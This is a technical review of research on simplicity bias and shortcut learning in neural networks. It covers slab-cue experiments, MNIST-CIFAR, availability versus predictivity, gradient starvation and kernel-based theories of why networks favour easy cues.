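Simplicity might be a way to rank cues of any kind. The claim is that, among cues that predict the label, a network adopts the one that needs the simplest rule. Studies define "simple" differently, and the predicted cue depends on the definition.

### Counting linear pieces

Shah and colleagues use cues that are single numbers between −1 and 1. In their linear cue, low values go with one label and high values with the other. In a slab cue, the label alternates from one interval, or slab, to the next. The table compares a linear cue with a five-slab cue.

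| Cue | Values that go with label A | Values that go with label B | Cuts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −1 to −0.1 | 0.1 to 1 | 1 |
| Five-slab | −1 to −0.76, −0.12 to 0.12, 0.76 to 1 | −0.56 to −0.32, 0.32 to 0.56 | 4 |

The simplicity of a cue is the smallest number of linear pieces a classifier needs to reach the best possible accuracy using only that cue. The linear cue needs one piece, and a cue with $k$ slabs needs $k-1$. Both cues in the table predict the label perfectly and leave a gap of 0.2 between neighbouring regions, so neither has an advantage in predictivity or label spacing.

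The definition does not account for how accurate a single cut would be. If one cut gave 99% accuracy and the last 1% required nine more, the cue would count as complex, although a network could learn most of it as easily as a linear cue. The slab cues avoid this ambiguity because they are symmetrical about zero, so a single cut is right at most 75% of the time when the labels are equally common.

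### The theorem for a small network

Shah and colleagues prove that a small network adopts a linear cue and neglects a three-slab cue. Each example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $d$ input numbers:

$$x_1=y,\qquad x_2=\frac{y+1}{2}\,\varepsilon,\qquad x_3,\dots,x_d\sim N(0,1).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a second fair coin toss between +1 and −1. The first number is the linear cue. The second is 0 when the label is −1, and either +1 or −1 when the label is +1, which makes three slabs. The rest are noise. The network has one layer of $k$ hidden units between input and output:

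$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d}w_{ij}x_i\Big),$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The output weights $v_j$ stay fixed at $+1/\sqrt{k}$ or $-1/\sqrt{k}$, and training changes only the $w_{ij}$. With high probability, the trained weights on the two cues satisfy

$$|w_{1j}|\approx\frac{2}{\sqrt{k}},\qquad |w_{2j}|=O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk}\,\log d}\right).$$

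The weight on the linear cue is therefore larger by a factor that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{d}$, and the weight on the slab cue hardly moves from its small starting value. The error on new examples becomes very small as $d$ grows, so ordinary test accuracy does not show that the network neglects the slab cue.

The network ignores the slab cue because training fits the linear cue first. The loss in the theorem is the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-yf(x))$. While it is positive, each step changes $w_{ij}$ in proportion to $v_j$ times the average of $yx_i$ over the examples that activate unit $j$. For the linear cue, $yx_1$ is always 1, and each unit is active on about half the examples, so a step of size $\eta$ adds about $\eta v_j/2$. For the slab cue, $yx_2$ is 0 under one label and equally often +1 and −1 under the other, so its average is close to 0. After about $4/\eta$ steps, the weight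 on the linear cue reaches $2v_j$. Half of the units then respond to a positive example, and together they contribute $\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{2}{\sqrt{k}}=1$ to the output. At an output of 1 the hinge loss is zero, so the weights stop changing before the network learns the slab cue.

The theorem requires very small initial weights, with variance $1/(dk\log^4 d)$. The number of inputs $d$ must exceed a multiple of $\sqrt{k}\log k$, and the number of training examples must be at least a multiple of $d^2$. Training consists of a few large steps, and the proof applies only while every example still has a positive loss. The theorem does not cover deeper networks or other losses.

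Shah and colleagues stress that this choice reduces the network's margin, the distance between the examples and the decision boundary. A classifier with a large margin would give both cues equal weight, and changing its answer would take a larger change to the input. They add that the result holds even when examples with different labels lie much closer together on the linear cue than on the slab cue.

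### One simple cue against 249

In the experiments, each example usually consisted of 50 numbers, one for the simplest cue and 49 for more complex ones. All the cues predicted the label perfectly. Shah and colleagues rotated the data at random so that no input carried a cue by itself. After training, they randomised either the simplest cue or all the others. The table gives results for networks with one hidden layer of 2,000 units. AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 1 if the network's scores separate the two classes perfectly and 0.5 if they are no better than chance.

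| Simplest cue | Competing cues | AUC, simplest cue randomised | AUC, all others randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 49 five-slab | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Linear | 249 five-slab | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Five-slab | 49 seven-slab | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Five-slab | 249 seven-slab | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The networks used only the simplest cue, even when 249 other cues gave the same answer. Randomising those other cues barely changed the networks' raw scores. Lack of capacity can't be the cause, because the same kinds of network learned the complex cues to 100% accuracy when the simplest cue was absent. Convolutional and recurrent networks behaved in the same way, as did fully connected networks with other optimisers, activation functions and scales of initial weights.

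The lower half of the table is more informative for prediction. A simple preference for linear cues wouldn't explain why networks favour five slabs over seven, since neither cue is linear. The number of pieces also correctly predicts this preference. But seven slabs in the same range are narrower than five, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of pieces from that of their width.

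The slab count can't be used to predict which cue a network will adopt when cues tie. In another dataset, every cue had five slabs, and separately trained networks relied on different cues depending on their random initial weights. A forecaster who didn't know those weights could identify the group of simplest cues but not which of them a given network would adopt.

### Handwritten digits joined to photographs

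To test the idea on images, Shah and colleagues built a dataset called MNIST-CIFAR. Each image has a handwritten digit from MNIST in the top half and a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 in the bottom half. In one class a zero is above a car, and in the other a one is above a truck. They trained four well-known convolutional networks on 50,000 of these images.

All four network designs relied on the digit. Randomising it reduced the AUC to about 0.5, while randomising the photograph left the AUC at 1.00. Yet one design, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. Changing the digits to one and four, or the photographs to aeroplanes and ships, made no difference.

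This experiment tests the count of linear pieces less directly than the slab data does, because nobody counted the pieces that either half requires, and the judgement that digits are simpler rests on intuition. A network that followed the photograph would also have made mistakes on nearly 5% of new images, while one that followed the digit made almost none, and this difference could account for some of the preference for digits.

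### When the simpler cue predicts less well

A neural network can adopt a simple cue over more predictive ones. In 10% of the examples, Shah and colleagues drew the linear cue's value from between −0.1 and 0.1 regardless of the label. A threshold at zero misclassifies half of those examples, so the cue's predictivity fell to 95%. The other 49 cues had seven slabs each and predicted the label perfectly.

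Shah and colleagues trained six fully connected networks of different widths and depths, searching for the training settings that gave each the best accuracy on held-out data. The networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples. Randomising all the seven-slab cues left accuracy at about 94.5%, but randomising the linear cue lowered it to just under 50%. The networks were 98.4% to 99.9% accurate on the training examples, so they had memorised most of the cases the linear cue got wrong without learning a rule that covered them.

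Here the preference lowered ordinary test accuracy by five points, even though the data didn't change between training and testing. Networks of this kind could learn the seven-slab cues from all 40,000 examples. But once a network follows the linear cue, only about 4,000 examples show that the cue is unreliable, and the experiment doesn't test whether 4,000 are enough to learn a seven-slab cue.

Hermann and Lampinen varied how often the simple cue matched the label in their experiment with strings of ones and zeros. The first 16 digits of each string carried the simple cue, where "simple" means that a single linear layer can extract it. The last 16 carried a hard cue based on exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when two digits differ and 0 when they are the same. No weighted sum of the two digits can compute XOR. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, and the simple cue matched it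 between 50% and 100% of the time, depending on the setting. Hermann and Lampinen trained a five-layer network on 256 examples, with five runs for each setting.

The network relied on the XOR cue when the easy cue's predictivity was low, but preferred the easy cue by the time its predictivity reached 80%. The switch therefore came somewhere between 50% and 80%, well below the XOR cue's 90%. If the two cues err independently, then at 80% they disagree on 26% of the examples, and the XOR cue is right in 18 of every 26 disagreements. The best possible classifier would therefore always follow the XOR cue, and a network that follows only the easy cue is ten percentage points less accurate.

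Decodability before training isn't enough to predict which cue a network will adopt. In the untrained network, the easy cue was more decodable than the XOR cue, which agrees with the network's preference for it at 80% predictivity. But the easy cue was just as decodable when it predicted nothing, and the network then relied on the XOR cue. A working predictor has to weigh simplicity against predictivity, and these results don't show how much weight each should get, because they cover only one hard cue at one level of predictivity.

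Hermann and Lampinen also found that two networks trained with a perfectly predictive easy cue developed much more similar activations than two networks that had to depend on the XOR cue. This suggests that there are more ways to compute a complicated rule than a simple one.

### Ensembles, adversarial training and starting weights

Shah and colleagues tried two standard ways of making networks more reliable, the first of which was to combine the predictions of several separately trained networks in an ensemble. On the dataset in which every cue had five slabs, single networks trained on a small sample were about 75% accurate. Ensembles of five and ten were roughly 15 and 20 points more accurate, because their members relied on different cues. The researchers then paired a linear cue of 75% predictivity with perfect seven-slab cues. Ensembles of three, five and ten all stayed at 75% accuracy,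 because every member followed the linear cue and made the same mistakes.

The second was adversarial training, which replaces each training input with a nearby version that the current network handles badly. The data had ten simple cues, with five slabs each and narrow gaps between the labels, and ten complex cues, with seven slabs each and gaps three times as wide. A classifier that combined all the five-slab cues could withstand changes of size 0.30, and one that used all twenty cues could withstand 0.62. The larger networks learned to withstand changes of up to 0.25 by combining several five-slab cues, but they did not learn to use any seven-slab cue. From 0.30 upwards, where they would have needed the seven-slab cues as well, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%.

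On MNIST-CIFAR, adversarial training raised accuracy on altered images from almost zero to over 98%, and Shah and colleagues report that the networks still ignored the photographs. But they also report about 50% accuracy with the photographs randomised, which would mean that the networks depended on the photographs. That result is probably mislabelled and should refer to randomised digits.

The starting weights had more effect. Shah and colleagues first trained a network to follow seven-slab cues, mixed its weights with random ones in various proportions, and continued training on data that also contained a linear cue. When the trained weights made up half of the mixture or less, the network came to rely on the linear cue alone. When it started from the unmixed trained weights, it also came to use the linear cue but kept some reliance on the seven-slab cues. Similarly, Scimeca and colleagues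 found that networks that had learned to follow shape in drawings switched to colour after a large enough disturbance.

### Dependence on a few directions

A count of linear pieces requires a list of cues, each already isolated as a number. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, propose a definition that needs no list. Treat an input as a point in a space of $d$ dimensions. Let $P$ project the point onto a small number of directions, and let $P_\perp$ keep everything else. A network $f$ shows simplicity bias in their sense if two conditions hold. The first is that for any two inputs $x^{(1)}$ and $x^{(2)}$,

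$$f\big(Px^{(1)}+P_\perp x^{(2)}\big)\approx f\big(x^{(1)}\big),$$

so the output stays the same when most of the input comes from a different example. The second is that a separate model trained only on $P_\perp x$ is accurate, which means that the ignored part did contain useful information. The test resembles randomising everything except one cue, with directions in the input space in place of a named cue.

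Morwani and colleagues then prove a broader theorem than the one for three slabs. The inputs must be independent of one another once the label is given. One of them, $x_1$, must separate the labels with a single cut, with all values at least $\gamma$ away from zero. None of the others may be linearly separable, and at least one of them must predict the label perfectly by a more complicated rule. There may be any number of these. An infinitely wide network with one hidden layer then converges, under some technical conditions, to a function that contains only $x_1$. Written out, their solution is

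$$f(x)=\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(1+\gamma x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-\gamma x_1)}{4\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}}.$$

The proof builds on an earlier result that such networks converge to the classifier with the largest margin. This is compatible with the finding that simpler rules have smaller margins, because the two margins are different quantities. Shah and colleagues measure how far an input must move to change the network's answer. In the newer theorem, the margin is the smallest value of $yf(x)$ across inputs, with the total size of the weights held fixed. This margin is largest when the network puts all its weight on the linear cue.

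The theorem requires $\gamma\geq 1, which puts the two labels at least 2 apart on the linear cue. It also requires every other cue to take the values 0 and 1 under opposite labels, and these are only 1 apart. The winning cue is therefore better spaced as well as simpler, and the theorem doesn't establish which advantage decides the outcome. The proof also assumes that the initial weights are scaled so that the network can adapt its hidden units to the data. Morwani and colleagues have a result for the alternative, in which the weights barely move during training, but only for a much more specialised dataset.

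They report that networks trained on real images, including the Waterbirds dataset, also depend on few directions. In Waterbirds, the background helps to predict the kind of bird, but those few directions could encode the background, the bird or a mixture of the two. An evaluator can use the definition to detect that a trained network neglects something useful, but would still have to find out what it neglects.

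Theoretical results that apply to more kinds of data have so far been less detailed. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) drops the assumption that a single linear boundary can separate the labels, along with other common assumptions about the structure of the data. It shows that when the weights start small, a simpler function computed from the data approximates early training. This proves that a simplicity bias exists but doesn't explicitly identify the cues that the network learns.

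### Whether the neglected cue is lost

Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer of networks and showed that a network may still represent a cue that its output ignores. In the car and truck images, though, this was clear only when the two halves of the image sometimes disagreed in training. So perhaps a network fails to represent a cue only when that cue perfectly matches another in training, which is probably rare outside constructed data.

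In the doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) examined the weights of networks trained on MNIST-CIFAR. He split each weight matrix into components ranked by size, where the largest contribute most to the layer's output. In a normally trained four-layer network, the two largest components of the first layer detected digits and carried little signal from the photograph. Exchanging the digits between the classes raised the error rate to nearly 100%, while exchanging the photographs had no effect. This replicates the original finding in a different kind of network.

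Yunis then trained a series of new networks on the same images. After each round, he recorded the three largest directions in every weight matrix and barred all later networks from using them. At first, the new networks used finer and finer details of the digits. They came to depend heavily on the photographs only after many rounds, when little of the digits remained usable. Exchanging the photographs then produced an error rate above 60%. Accuracy on new images fell during this shift because the photographs are harder to classify.

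A linear probe on the middle layers told cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy in networks from early rounds and 69.3% in networks from late rounds. The late figure varied by about four points, roughly the size of the gain, so this is weak evidence that the later networks represented the photographs better. The early figure is more informative because it is close to the 61.4% that Kirichenko and colleagues obtained from control networks that had never seen a car or a truck, although theirs is worst-group accuracy and the networks differ. The comparison suggests that a network trained on perfectly matched halves learns little about the harder half.

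### From constructed cues to natural ones

The most serious objection to the paper by Shah and colleagues came from a conference referee, who argued that one can always construct a dataset on which an algorithm that prefers simple rules will fail, so the practical relevance of such datasets needs separate evidence. The same referee asked whether MNIST is necessarily less complex than CIFAR-10, and noted that the paper offers no way to measure simplicity except in datasets where it is known by construction. Another referee suspected that the usual training loss caused the preference for simple rules, since earlier work had found that a modified loss made networks learn more than the simplest solution.

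Applying the results from these datasets to spurious cues in general requires an assumption, which Shah and colleagues state as "we hypothesize that spurious features are simple". Their experiments don't test it, because whether the digit or the photograph is the core cue depends on what the network is for. When the core cue is the simpler one, the same preference leads the network to the cue its designers want.

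For some images, we can roughly work out what the count of linear pieces implies. If a red or blue figure appears on a black background, a single linear piece gives its colour wherever it lies, by subtracting the total blue in the image from the total red. Total brightness nearly does the same for size. But no weighted sum of pixels can reliably tell one shape from another when the figures move and turn. This fits the order that Scimeca and colleagues found in a convolutional network, with colour and size ahead of shape and orientation, although it doesn't explain why colour came ahead of size. By the same reasoning, a metal marker that always appears in one corner of an X-ray is a simple cue, because it brightens the same few pixels.

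The method does not work for most photographs. Nobody knows how many linear pieces it takes to recognise elephant skin or a grassy background from raw pixels, and a convolutional network may learn a repeated pattern easily even if the count is very large. For such cues, simplicity has to be measured relative to the network that will learn them.

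## Availability against predictivity

The experiments with linear and slab cues showed that a network may adopt an easy cue over a more predictive one. To find out how much easier a cue must be to make up for a given loss of predictivity, researchers have to vary the two properties separately. Hermann and colleagues did this with artificial data in which they could make a cue easier or harder to extract without changing how well it predicted the label.

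### Two hidden cues

Each example starts from a label $y$, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the shortcut and $z_c$ for the core cue. The hidden numbers follow normal distributions with variance 1 and means $y\mu_s$ and $y\mu_c$. The researchers also set how strongly the two numbers vary together within a class. The sign of a hidden number is the best guess at the label from that number alone, so the predictivity of cue $i$ is

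$$\rho_i=\Pr\big(y=\mathrm{sign}(z_i)\big)=\tfrac12\Big(1+\mathrm{erf}\big(\mu_i/\sqrt2\big)\Big),$$

where erf is the error function, which gives areas under the normal curve. A mean of 0.5 gives a predictivity of 69%, a mean of 1.28 gives 90% and a mean of 1.5 gives 93%.

The network receives only an input of 100 numbers that mixes the two cues:

$$x=\alpha_s w_s z_s+\alpha_c w_c z_c.$$

Here $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random unit vectors, and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ are the *amplification* of each cue. A larger amplification makes the cue vary over a wider range, much as if the same information appeared in more places. This doesn't change predictivity, because multiplying a number by a positive factor doesn't change its sign. The second way to change availability is *nesting*, in which a cue first passes through some layers of a random nonlinear network. This preserves the information, but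 the network being trained needs a more complicated function to recover it.

To measure reliance, Hermann and colleagues test the trained network on a 30 × 30 grid of hidden values, where the two signs disagree half the time. With the network's answers $\hat y_j$ coded as 0 and 1, and $n=900$ test points,

$$\text{reliance}=\frac2n\left(\Big|\sum_j\hat y_j\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,j})\Big|-\Big|\sum_j\hat y_j\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,j})\Big|\right).$$

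The score is 1 for a network that follows only the shortcut and −1 for one that follows only the core cue. A network that follows the shortcut in four out of five conflicts, and both cues when they agree, scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The shortcut bias is the reliance that the best statistical classifier would not have shown:

$$\text{bias}=\text{reliance}_{\text{model}}-\text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}.$$

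The optimal classifier for these data is a straight boundary, which linear discriminant analysis can find. In the main experiments, the core cue had a predictivity of 90% and the two cues had a covariance of 0.6 within each class. If the shortcut's predictivity is 85%, the optimal classifier gives it about 40% of the core cue's weight and has a reliance of about −0.67. A network that followed each cue in half of the conflicts would have a reliance of 0, and so a shortcut bias of 0.67. A positive bias therefore doesn't mean the network follows the shortcut more often than the core cue.

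### Amplification, depth and area

Hermann and colleagues' standard network had eight layers of 128 units and trained on 3,200 examples. When both cues had a predictivity of 90%, it preferred the more amplified one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, the network preferred it even if it was less predictive. They found the same pattern with covariances of 0.4 and 0.8.

The bias also depended on the network's depth and type of unit. It grew with the number of layers when the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much as the core cue and predictivity was 85%. In a smaller network, with equally predictive cues and an amplification ratio of 32, nonlinear units (ReLU or tanh) produced a larger bias than linear ones. Networks with a single hidden layer showed little bias with linear units and a clear bias with nonlinear ones.

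Nesting had a similar effect to amplification. When both cues were amplified equally but the core cue had passed through more random layers, the networks preferred the spurious cue, which had fewer layers to undo. This is consistent with the preference for simple rules in the slab experiments.

Hermann and colleagues then used images, and amplified the shortcut by enlarging its object. Each image contained a circle and a square in random positions, and the two hidden numbers determined their colours. The base area was 400 pixels, and the shortcut's object could be up to five times as large. A convolutional network, ResNet-18, relied more on the larger object as the difference in area grew. At four times the area, the network was biased towards the shortcut even when the shortcut predicted the label less well than the other cue. The comparison is well controlled because both cues are colours,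 which a network can process in the same way. Even the largest object covered only about 4% of the image.

### Birds on backgrounds, and faces

The Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on 1,200 of these images to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They kept the bird's predictivity at 99% and varied how often the background matched the bird. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on test images where bird and background agreed and fell where they conflicted. An optimal classifier's accuracy would have changed far less. The networks showed the same pattern on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, where the core label was whether annotators had marked the face as attractive and the other cue was whether the person was smiling.

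Predictivity couldn't account for how heavily the network relied on the background, so Hermann and colleagues conclude that the background is more available than the bird. Because they argue by elimination, they attribute any other cause of that reliance to availability, including the difficulty of learning what a waterbird looks like from 1,200 pictures.

Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of background, turned the background grey, blurred it or added noise. In each case, networks classified more of the conflicting images by the bird. The researchers trained at least 500 networks for each kind of change. The trends also appeared in a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with only its last layer trained on the birds. However, heavy noise or blurring may destroy part of the difference between land and water, which would lower the background's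 predictivity as well as its availability. This objection applies less to partly covering the background or enlarging the bird.

### What the kernel theory predicts

Hermann and colleagues also derive a rule for when availability outweighs predictivity. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a similarity function between inputs that approximates how a very wide network learns. If two inputs are highly similar under the kernel, a training step that corrects the output on one also changes the output on the other. The kernel for a linear network is the dot product of the inputs, while for a ReLU network it also depends nonlinearly on the angle between them.

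The derivation writes the amplifications as $a_1$ and $a_2$ and has four steps:

1. Find the kernel's eigenfunctions, the functions that the kernel only rescales when it averages them over the data, and write the learned output as a sum of them.
2. Multiply the amplification of each cue $i$ by a factor $b_i$ and compute how well the new output aligns with the old one.
3. Differentiate this alignment $m$ times with respect to $b_i$, at the point where both factors are 1. The result, $\zeta_i$, is the sensitivity to cue $i$.
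4. Compare $|\zeta_1|$ and $|\zeta_2|$ at the lowest $m$ for which they differ.

For a linear network they never differ, so it has no availability bias. One can see why without the calculation: if somebody doubles a cue, a linear model can halve its weight and give the same output. For a ReLU network the first eight derivatives are equal and the ninth is not. If $p_i=a_i\mu_i$ is the amplification of cue $i$ multiplied by its mean, the difference is

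$$|\zeta_1|-|\zeta_2|=\frac{5670\,(p_1p_2)^8}{(p_1^2+p_2^2)^9}\,\big(p_1^2-p_2^2\big).$$

Only the last bracket can be negative, so the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product $a_i\mu_i$. The direction of the availability bias is

$$\mathrm{sign}\Big[(a_1-a_2)\big(a_1^2\mu_1^2-a_2^2\mu_2^2\big)\Big],$$

where +1 means a bias towards the more available cue and −1 a bias towards the less available one. Take $\mu_1=0.5$ and $\mu_2=1.5$, which correspond to predictivities of about 0.69 and 0.93, and let $a_2=1$.

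| $a_1$ | $a_1\mu_1$ | $a_2\mu_2$ | Sign | Favoured cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −1 | Cue 2, the more predictive |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | Neither |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | +1 | Cue 1, the more available |

The network relies more on the less predictive cue when that cue is amplified three times as much as the other. If the two cues are equally predictive, the network always relies more on the more available one.

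A forecaster would want a threshold like this, but the proof depends on several approximations. It covers only very wide two-layer networks, and it replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic function of similar shape. It also assumes that examples of the same class vary very little. But a cue predicts imperfectly only when examples vary enough for some to fall on the wrong side of zero, so as the variation shrinks, both cues become almost perfectly predictive whatever their means. The threshold of 3 is therefore not a reliable forecast for cues with predictivities of 0.69 and 0.93.

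The rule also predicts only which cue a network will rely on more, not how much more. The sign is the same at $a_1=3.1$ and at $a_1=300$, although a network might use the weaker cue only slightly more than the stronger one in the first case and exclusively in the second. For the predictivities in the depth experiment, 85% and 90%, the rule puts the switch at an amplification ratio of about 1.24. Hermann and colleagues used a ratio of 64 in that experiment and report no comparison between the rule's threshold and the ratio at which their networks switched.

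### Why the available cue wins during training

A network learns a more available cue sooner, which slows its learning of every other cue. Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect *gradient starvation* in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They studied inputs in which one feature appeared in every example and another in only some. The more frequent feature reduced the rarer one's gradient, the signal that determines how training changes the weights.

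The arithmetic is simple for cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. Let $m=yf(x)$ be the network's score for the correct label of a two-class example. The example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

This is 0.5 at the start, when $m=0$, and falls to 0.018 if the network learns one cue well enough to reach $m=4$. The example then changes the weights about 28 times less, including weights that could have extracted another cue. The effect is extreme in the theorem about slab cues, where the loss reaches exactly zero and training stops.

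Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, show the effect with points on a plane. Two classes form interlocking curves, and a network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. They then shift the points just enough for a straight line to separate the classes. The network now uses only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary runs very close to the points. Longer training, several standard regularisers and a different architecture don't restore the curved boundary.

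Their formal definition concerns how strongly a trained network responds to each feature. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ and $z_j^*$ the network's final response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0,$$

so making one feature stronger lowers the response to the other. They prove that this happens for a very wide network with two classes and two slightly coupled features of unequal strength. But the features in the theorem are mathematical directions in the kernel, which needn't match cues such as colour or shape. Hermann and colleagues also object that strength in this sense combines predictivity with availability. The theorem supports the mechanism but doesn't supply an availability score for a named cue.

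Gradient starvation readily explains why a network neglects a second cue that agrees with the first. It is less obvious why it would neglect a perfect core cue in favour of a shortcut that makes mistakes. The examples the shortcut gets wrong still have a large loss and gradient, and the core cue would classify all of them correctly. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, attribute this to training's bias towards large margins. An example's margin here is the score $m$ for its correct label.

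Their example is a linear model with the inputs

$$x=(Bz,\;y,\;\delta).$$

The first input is a shortcut $z$ multiplied by $B=10$, where $z$ equals the label in 90% of training examples. The second input is the label itself, so it is a perfect core cue. The remaining 298 inputs, $\delta$, are random noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly. Puli and colleagues then tested it on new examples in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, and accuracy fell below 40%. A model that used the second input alone would have scored 100%.

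When several linear rules separate the training data, training with cross-entropy approaches the one that gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest total weight. The shortcut input is 10 times larger than the core cue, so a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut adds as much to the margin as a weight of 1 on the core cue. The shortcut misclassifies the exceptions, but the model can memorise them by their noise. If there are 10,000 noise inputs and the model adds one exception's noise values to its weights, that exception's score rises by about 10,000 units. Every other example's score changes by a random amount, typically about 100 units. The model can therefore correct a few exceptions with little effect on the rest.

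Puli and colleagues prove that this combination wins under certain conditions. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $k$ the number of exceptions and $d$ the number of inputs, and let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be constants. If $n$ is large enough and

$$k<\frac{n}{10},\qquad d\ge C_1k\log(3n),\qquad B>C_2\sqrt{d/k},$$

then, with high probability, the shortcut contributes more to the output than the core cue does. The theorem can apply even when the model has fewer weights than there are examples, so an excess of weights isn't necessary for shortcut learning.

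The choice of loss explains why this seems to contradict Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear networks have no availability bias. They trained with squared error, which lets a model compensate for a cue's amplification without penalty. When the total size of the weights matters, as it does in the limit of cross-entropy training, a linear model can still favor an amplified cue because using it takes smaller weights.

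### Whether the margin is the cause

If large margins cause the problem, a loss that prevents them should reduce it. Puli and colleagues prove that in their linear example, with fewer inputs than training examples, a model with the same margin on every training example uses only the core cue. They then designed losses that penalise margins above a threshold. These reduced shortcut learning on several vision and language tasks, without labels for the shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar penalty, called spectral decoupling, which adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|f\|^2$ to the loss, where $f$ is the network's outputs and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. In their example with points on a plane, it restored the curved boundary.

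Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, reply that a shortcut can dominate even when the margin is controlled. They analyse a linear network on data that form clusters, where most examples belong to clusters that share the shortcut. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the weight that squared-error training gives to cluster $k$ has the size

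$$|w_k|=\frac{\pi_k\|\mu_k\|}{\sigma^2+\pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the examples, $\mu_k$ its centre and $\sigma^2$ the average variance within clusters. Compare a cluster with 45% of the examples to one with 5%, both with centres at distance 1 from zero. If the variance is 0.1, their weights are 0.82 and 0.33. If it is 0.001, the weights are 0.998 and 0.980, so the imbalance almost disappears. In this model, then, the majority cue dominates because examples within a cluster differ from one another.

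Controlling the margin with a penalty on outputs doesn't fully remove this imbalance. A strong penalty keeps every output close to zero, where the cross-entropy loss is almost a straight line. The total loss is then approximately $-\frac12yf+\frac{\lambda}{2}f^2$, which has the same minimum as the squared error between $f$ and a scaled-down label. Lim and colleagues prove that the ratios between the weights approach those of squared-error training as the penalty grows, and squared-error training already favours the larger clusters.

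Both results can be true because they assume different data. In the example by Puli and colleagues, the core input equals the label exactly, so squared-error training would also find the rule that uses it alone. In the clustered data, no linear rule gives every example the same margin. Lim and colleagues also report that ResNet-18 still learned shortcuts on Waterbirds and CelebA with the penalty in place, but their evidence for this is slight. On Waterbirds, the networks' answers matched a "shortcut label" in about 83% of test images and the true label in about 82%. On CelebA, the figures were 95.3% and 95.1%. The preference for large margins is probably one of several causes of shortcut learning.

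### Two ways to compute availability

For real images, nobody sets the amplification of a cue, so a forecaster needs to measure availability. Lim and colleagues propose a score based on the kernel. Let $g$ be a list that gives each image a label of +1 or −1 according to one cue, and let $K$ be the table of kernel similarities between all pairs of images. The availability of the cue is

$$A(K,g)=\frac{g^{\top}Kg}{\|g\|^2\,\|K\|_F},$$

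where $\|K\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score is high when the kernel treats images with the same cue value as similar. Equivalently, it is high when the cue lines up with the kernel's top eigenfunctions, the patterns that a wide network learns fastest.

The score was estimated from 500 training images. In Colored-MNIST, handwritten digits from 0 to 4 form one class and those from 5 to 9 the other, and colour matches the class in 95% of the images. In Patched-MNIST, a small patch in the corner replaces colour as the shortcut. The table gives the availability of the shortcut label minus that of the true label after 1,000 training steps with cross-entropy, over five runs.

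| Dataset | Network | Difference in availability |
|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | Two-layer ReLU | 0.098 ± 0.013 |
| Patched-MNIST | Two-layer ReLU | 0.016 ± 0.006 |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-18, pretrained | 0.015 ± 0.045 |
| CelebA | ResNet-18, pretrained | 0.020 ± 0.016 |

All the differences are positive, as the theory requires, although the variation in the Waterbirds difference is three times as large as the difference itself. With the two other losses that Lim and colleagues tried, the Waterbirds difference was 0.018 and varied by less than 0.01.

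The availability score also depends on correlations in the data. Suppose half the images are red, and a kernel gives a similarity of 1 to images of the same colour and 0 to all other pairs. Colour then scores 0.71, and a shape that varies independently of colour scores 0. If the shape matches the colour in 95% of images, its score rises to 0.57, although the kernel doesn't depend on shape. Lim and colleagues observed a similar effect for shortcuts, whose availability rose as they matched the true label more often. Because the score partly reflects predictivity, it can't be used to weigh availability against predictivity.

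*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* uses a simpler measure that requires no network. It divides the images into groups by cue, averages each group into a single image, and computes how much of the total variation between images the differences between these averages explain:

$$\text{share}=\frac{\sum_c N_c\|\mu_c-\mu\|^2}{\sum_i\|x_i-\mu\|^2}.$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of images in group $c$, $\mu_c$ their average and $\mu$ the average of all images. In a version of Colored-MNIST where colour matched the class 90% of the time, colour explained 25.43% of the variance and the digit class 16.61%. The study also proves that, under some conditions on the data, the leading directions of variance approximate those of the kernel. A network learns the kernel's leading directions early.

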